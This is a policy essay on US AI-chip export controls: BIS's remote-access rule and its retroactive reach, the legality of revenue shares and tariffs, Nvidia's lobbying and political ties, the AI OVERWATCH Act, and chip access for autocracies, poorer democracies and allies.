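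Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand older Ascend chips, in quantities of no more than a few thousand. The clearest switch to Huawei has been inside China, where DeepSeek plans to train its next model on Huawei chips. But Singh reports that other large Chinese technology companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's software for training.

### Whether the remote-access ban dates from 2023

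The most serious complaint about the November rule is that BIS applied part of it retroactively. BIS interpreted its 2023 rule as already covering data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. The new limit of 12 million TPP applies only from November 2026.

The old and new tests catch different companies. Suppose a small operator has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese lab. That is below the new limit, but by BIS's reading, a seller who knew of the arrangement has needed a licence since 2023, so the rental may already have broken the law. A large operator that rents 8,000 of its 20,000 H100s to Chinese firms passes the old test, because they use only 40 per cent of its chips, but 8,000 is more than ten times the new limit.

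BIS has an argument because the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule is broad. It clearly covered a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia. A Chinese company that has a Malaysian firm buy the chips and rents most of them gets much the same benefit. The test also avoids covering ordinary cloud companies with a mix of customers.

But BIS had given the opposite impression for years. It advised in January 2009 that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, gives the same impression.

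American courts generally do not let an agency punish people without fair warning of what it prohibited. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside penalties against television broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its indecency policy after the broadcasts. An operator could make a similar argument about chips. BIS generally has five years to bring a case, so sellers could remain uncertain about their first shipments under the 2023 rule until late 2028.

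BIS wants companies to report their own past violations, but a company that does so admits breaking a rule it believes did not exist. Staying silent risks a heavier penalty if BIS wins the argument. BIS's reading of the law may also make its future advice less useful, because an operator who gets a written answer in 2027 will know that the agency could later say the law had always meant something else.

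The rule handles future sales better, because sellers must now warn buyers that they will need permission if they later start renting above the limit to Chinese firms. Buyers who know this before signing can factor the risk into their price.

### What would make access predictable

All the camps say they would give buyers more certainty. Supporters of denial want Congress to write the limits into law so that presidents cannot bargain them away. The Biden officials who wrote the Diffusion Rule published exact quantities for each country, and the Trump administration offers negotiated deals. Opponents of controls say the restrictions themselves make American supply uncertain.

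Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite controls, makes that last argument. It says the chip measures in the defence bill would add cost and uncertainty and could lead customers to bypass the United States. It cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But Huawei shipped those chips inside China, where Beijing steers buyers towards it, so the figures do not show that customers elsewhere are leaving. The article also praises Trump for abandoning the Diffusion Rule, but that was one of the reversals that made American policy hard to predict.

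A statute is the hardest of these to reverse. Congress took about 14 years to let presidents loosen the satellite controls, which shows that a statute can last a long time even when it is a mistake. The chip measures may be less permanent. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports a proposed Blackwell ban of at least 18 months. If the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026 and Congress does not renew the ban, it could lapse in mid-2028.

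The House version of the AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would also have made individual licences less certain. The Commerce Department would have had to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could have blocked them by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would rarely have stopped a sale he wanted. But each of these sales would have had to wait a month and face public debate.

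These measures are mainly commitments to keep certain chips from China, but allies want a promise of supply. A treaty could include one, although the history of nuclear fuel suggests that its protection would be limited. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur power station with fuel for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress barred such exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. France took over the supply in 1982. India had given Washington a reason to stop, but the episode shows that a later law can override a long-term agreement. When India negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States in 2007, it obtained American support for a fuel reserve and a promise to help find other suppliers if deliveries stopped. A chip agreement could similarly promise spare parts and software updates for systems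 that a buyer already has.

Published thresholds let a company work out in advance whether it needs a licence, but BIS can change them without notice and, as the H20 case shows, can also act without changing them. The November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the licence list, and a Thai company has no control over how BIS rates Thailand's cooperation. Buyers also can't easily tell who will decide. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

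Removing the controls would not guarantee Chinese companies a supply of chips. They bought A100s freely until the US restricted sales in 2022, and a new administration could restore a ban just as quickly. Nvidia can also stop supplying a chip for its own reasons, as it has with the H200.

The strongest argument against fixed rules is that sellers and buyers find ways around them. Nvidia did so with the A800, H800 and H20, and Chinese labs rented chips they could not import. The new 12 million TPP limit has a similar weakness. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at every one. It could not easily train one large model on those 7,000 chips, but it could run finished models and small experiments on them. Officials who can act by letter, without publishing a limit first, can close such gaps faster.

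Unpredictable rules have a similar drawback, because buyers who expect a ban stock up. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, before the H20 letter. Still, a sudden ban may let through fewer chips than one announced long in advance.

The objection to advance notice is much weaker for allies. Promising Polish or Japanese buyers a year's notice of new restrictions would not help Chinese engineers design a chip that stays within the limits. The same promise would be riskier in Malaysia or Thailand, where BIS fears that buyers pass chips on to China, because smugglers could also use the year to buy chips.

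## What democracies gain and lose under each arrangement

Buyers may have good reason to object to who made a rule even if they can predict it. Most people who would suffer from a dangerous chip sale or a needless ban have no part in the decision. The arrangements differ in who decides and who bears the consequences.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can check them | Who bears most of the cost |
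|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rivals by law | Congress | Voters, and courts on constitutional grounds | Chip and tool makers that lose Chinese sales, including allied ones |
| Leave sales to companies | Executives | Shareholders and customers | Everyone a dangerous sale would harm |
| Sell on the government's terms | The president and his officials | Congress, mostly after the event | Buyers with little influence in Washington |
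| Share chips among allies | Member governments | Their parliaments, if the agreement needs their approval | Countries left out, and members' companies that lose sales |

### What officials can decide alone

The 2018 export control law gives the president's officials unusual freedom, because they don't have to give notice of new rules and face little court review. They also keep licences confidential, so the public learned which Chinese companies could buy H200s mainly from the applications Mast published six months after the last approval.

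Secrecy is reasonable because a licence file may contain trade secrets or intelligence about the buyer, but it also hides pressure on the people who review the files. Licensing staff were reportedly pressured to rush the H200 approvals, and Warren told the Senate hearing that the Commerce Department had "reportedly muzzled" investigators looking into Megaspeed. Neither claim is proven, and the department says it handled Megaspeed properly.

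Officials also disagree among themselves, which can work as a check. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote BIS's November rule and that BIS has distanced itself from it. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called BIS's move unprecedented. The article also reports Trump's remark that Lutnick may have held off blacklisting Megaspeed to avoid an escalation with China. If so, the administration put diplomacy ahead of enforcement for months without telling Congress or the public. Other departments eventually prevailed, but only because the president let them.

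### Whether the government may take a cut

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling H20 and MI308 chips in China, in return for export licences. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated him down to 15. For the H200, the administration chose a 25 per cent tariff instead.

Under the US Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court applied this to a harbour tax of 0.125 per cent of a cargo's value. The government called the tax a fee for using the ports, but the Court struck it down for exports because it depended on the cargo's value and not on the services the ship used. A government share of chip revenue also depends on value, and the government provides no matching service. The government's best defence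 is probably that a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China is not exported from any American state.

The 2018 law is a clearer obstacle, because it forbids any fee in connection with an application for an export licence, and a payment that a company makes to get a licence looks like such a fee. That August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not put the 15 per cent share into a regulation.

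The tariff is more carefully designed. Import duties are legal, and a 1962 trade law lets the president impose them when imports threaten national security. Courts have usually deferred to presidents who use it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff was introduced alongside the new licensing policy and covers chips at the same performance thresholds. But it exempts chips for American data centres, so it falls mainly on chips that enter the country for testing and then leave for China. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on cheese made for export because the tax applied equally to cheese sold at home, but that reasoning does not support a tariff that exempts most chips staying in the country.

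The 15 per cent share was therefore probably illegal, and the tariff is legally doubtful but has a better chance in court. A judge may never decide either question, because the companies that pay have the clearest right to sue, and they want the licences. Congress banned licence fees so that officials could not sell permission, but the ban has little effect when the buyer does not want to challenge the fee.

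### Company influence over security policy

Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act in 2025 was mostly ordinary lobbying. The chip makers' trade association also opposed the bill, while Microsoft, a major chip buyer, supported it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). Negotiators dropped the measure from the defence bill in private talks after the Senate had passed it.

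Nvidia's critics are more troubled by its closeness to the president. Warren said at the hearing that Huang had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him at Mar-a-Lago, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million for the new White House ballroom. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, says the reported ballroom gift came months before the H200 approval, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The timing does not prove that Nvidia received the approval in exchange for the gift. Sacks had publicly argued for selling to China, so the administration had a policy reason for the approval whether or not the money mattered.

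Warren also said that Trump apparently still owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and that Lutnick's family holds some. House Democrats are investigating whether holdings linked to the family affected Lutnick's decisions, Lau and colleagues report, but nobody has shown that the holdings did.

In November 2026 the White House influenced Nvidia instead. After Huang resigned over an affair, Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him, and by 23 November the board had reversed its decision. Five Democratic senators said Americans "deserve to know why the president intervened in this extraordinary manner". Huang now owes his job partly to Trump, whose officials decide what Nvidia may sell, so he has a reason to avoid disagreeing publicly with the president.

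Supporters of leaving sales to companies can fairly argue that licensing causes much of the lobbying over chip sales, since a company that needs no permission to sell has less reason to pay for dinners with politicians. But company executives, whom voters cannot remove, would then make the security judgement.

Some of the pressure on Congress was harder to trace. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, by the former State Department lawyer Joe Khawam (2026), describes a campaign against the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026. Within two days, around a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill, two of them with the same typo. The publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm but did not identify who had paid. Mast blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection. His committee then passed the bill by 42 votes to 2, so Nvidia's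 side lost a recorded vote a few weeks after winning in closed negotiations.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would change

Mast's House bill treats AI chips for China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries much like weapons. Congress would have 30 days to block each sale by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*.

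Congress could once block some executive actions by its own vote, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that this unconstitutionally bypassed the president. If the president vetoes a resolution blocking a chip sale, two-thirds of each house must vote to override him. In the Congress that meets in January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. With everyone voting, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

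The record on arms sales suggests that Congress would rarely block a chip sale. Presidents have had to notify Congress of major arms sales since 1976. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against them, Khawam reports, and none has blocked a sale. In 2019 both houses voted against weapons for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

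Congress influences arms sales mostly through an informal review before it receives formal notice. The State Department shows proposed sales to the relevant committees, typically 20 to 40 days before giving that notice. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally waits and negotiates. No law requires it to, and in February 2025 the administration overrode such an objection to an $8 billion arms sale to Israel. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chip sales, because the administration opposes the purpose of the bill.

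The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks and Warren introduced with four colleagues on 30 April, would give Congress no vote on individual sales. Officials would still have to send each licence to congressional committees 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in summer. They would also have to make several written certifications, which could matter more than a vote. For example, they would have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer supports the Chinese military, directly or indirectly. An official could hardly sign that for Tencent or Alibaba while they are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

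Another certificate states that the sale will not harm the American lead in total installed computing power. Every chip sold to China adds to China's total, so no sale could qualify under a strict reading, but a lenient official could call the effect of any one shipment negligible. With little court review, the certificates' accuracy would depend on officials' honesty and their fear of having to defend a false one before a committee.

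The Senate bill would require officials to refuse export licences for the strongest chips. It sets the line at 21,000 TPP, where BIS already presumes denial. It would also ban any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with at least 4,800 TPP, which is less than a third of the H200's performance. That clause would stop Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20 to fall just under a limit. It would also quickly shrink the exception for older chips, since Nvidia says it no longer ships the H200 and any successor would be too new to qualify.

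Trump has said repeatedly that he opposes selling Blackwells to China, and Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) presents the bill as affirming his policy. But the bill's clause on newer, weaker chips goes further than he has. He called selling less advanced chips "a good thing, not a bad thing" on the day BIS announced its November rule, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

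Accounts of how long the ban would last differ partly because lawmakers kept changing it. The April bill has no end date, although officials could alter the thresholds starting 24 months after the administration submits a strategy for winning the AI race. By July, senators had shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, according to a press report reposted as Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). Until negotiators release the merged text, outsiders cannot be sure whether Eastland's 18 months or Lau and colleagues' permanent ban is right. Both accounts could describe a permanent ban whose thresholds officials may loosen later.

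The length of the ban determines which president makes the next decision. If Trump signs the bill at the end of December 2026 and the ban lapses after 18 months, he will have almost seven months left in office to approve Blackwell sales. With a two-year ban, he would have about three weeks.

Putting the Act into the defence bill also makes it harder to veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump needs the bill to fund the military and the war with Iran, so he will have to accept almost anything in it. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

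Passing chip limits through the defence bill weakens democratic control, because members of Congress will vote on the whole bill rather than on chips alone, and a few leaders are settling the wording in private. Voters also chose a new Congress in November, which will not have written the law. These objections are less serious because the leaders of both parties have supported tighter limits.

Khawam would prefer that Congress review sales of even the strongest chips one by one, as it does with arms, because a statutory ban can stay in force after the reasons for it are gone. That would be more flexible, but the president could usually win a dispute with Congress over a sale.

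### Selling chips to autocracies

The usual objection to selling chips to an undemocratic government is that it will use them to watch its own people. Limiting the number of chips sold does little to prevent this, because surveillance needs few of them. Suppose that each of a country's 10 million people writes 100 messages a day, of about 30 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). That is 30 billion tokens a day, or about 350,000 a second. If an H100 running a mid-sized model processes 5,000 tokens a second, about 70 chips could process every message in the country.

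The UAE has about that many people, and G42's licence alone covers 35,000 chips, each more powerful than an H100. The conditions the administration announced included no limit on domestic surveillance. The risk has some basis, since in 2021 three former American intelligence and military employees admitted to prosecutors that they had provided hacking services to an Emirati company without the required export licence.

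Huawei, the alternative supplier, has offered up to a few thousand chips, which is too few to equip a giant data centre but far more than the 70 in the example. Refusing to sell American chips to a Gulf government would therefore limit its ability to train large models much more than its ability to read messages. A democracy may still refuse to take part in repression that it cannot prevent, but it should not expect the refusal to protect many people.

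American companies will run most of the Gulf capacity and could cut off a customer that used it for repression, but only if their contracts or their government required it. Buyers can also influence sellers. In September 2025 the *New York Times* reported that an Emirati state-backed firm had used a digital currency from the Trump family's crypto company for a $2 billion investment. The plan became public two weeks before the American and Emirati governments unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. The newspaper found no evidence that one deal was explicitly offered in return for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest.

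### What poorer democracies can claim

Indonesia and Brazil choose their governments in competitive elections and the UAE does not. Yet under the November rule, Emirati buyers get a presumption of approval, while Indonesian and Brazilian buyers face case-by-case review. BIS has legitimate reasons for the difference, the risk of diversion and the UAE's military support, but as a result a country gains nothing under the rule from being a democracy.

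Meeting modest requests from poorer democracies would take very little of the chip supply. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. If 50 countries each received that many, the total would be 85,000, less than 0.4 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make this year. A university or health ministry could do useful work with far fewer than 1,700, for instance by adapting an open model to a local language.

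For most of these countries, cost is a bigger obstacle than the export rules. Kenya and Ghana are not on the November rule's list of five, but 1,700 H100s at $25,000 each would cost them $42.5 million before buildings and electricity. Cheap loans would help them more than looser licensing. The caps in the Diffusion Rule would mostly have affected richer countries with companies ready to build large data centres.

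The Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would make American companies the main channel for AI chips abroad. It would exempt "trusted" American companies from certain licence requirements if they keep ownership and control of the chips, except in China and other arms-embargoed countries. A hospital in Jakarta could then rent chips from an American cloud company more easily than it could buy them. Officials would also consider extending the exemption to allies, but the bill defines allies as the countries in Country Group A, which excludes Indonesia and almost all of Africa.

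Renting AI chips is often the better choice for a hospital, because the hospital then needs no building or engineers to run them. But a government that rents them gives a foreign company, subject to foreign law, the power to switch off a public service. A poorer democracy has less money than the European Union to protect itself from this.

### What say allied publics have

Rules made in Washington bind people who cannot vote there, and political philosophers disagree about who should have a say in them. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone affected by a decision deserves a say in it, then practically everyone in the world deserves a vote on almost everything. Others would give a say only to people whom a law binds. By that test, a Malaysian data-centre owner that now needs American permission to rent out chips it already owns has a strong claim, and so would Dutch engineers if the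 MATCH Act restricted their repair work in China. A student in São Paulo has a much weaker claim if the rules only mean a longer wait for a better chatbot.

At present these people can send BIS comments on the November rule until 19 January, which BIS may ignore. Their governments can lobby, as Berendsen has done. They could also forbid their companies to obey. Since 1996 the European Union has prohibited compliance with certain American sanctions, including those on Cuba. But when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies left Iran anyway rather than lose the American market. ASML, which needs American parts, would face the same choice.

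An agreement among allies would give their publics more say, but how much depends on its form. Dutch ministers answer to a parliament that normally has to approve treaties. Pax Silica consists of declarations, which governments signed without parliamentary ratification. A binding treaty would give Dutch voters real influence, and the power to delay a measure that most Americans think protects them. In the United States, a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators present, which is far harder to get than the simple majority that can pass a defence bill.
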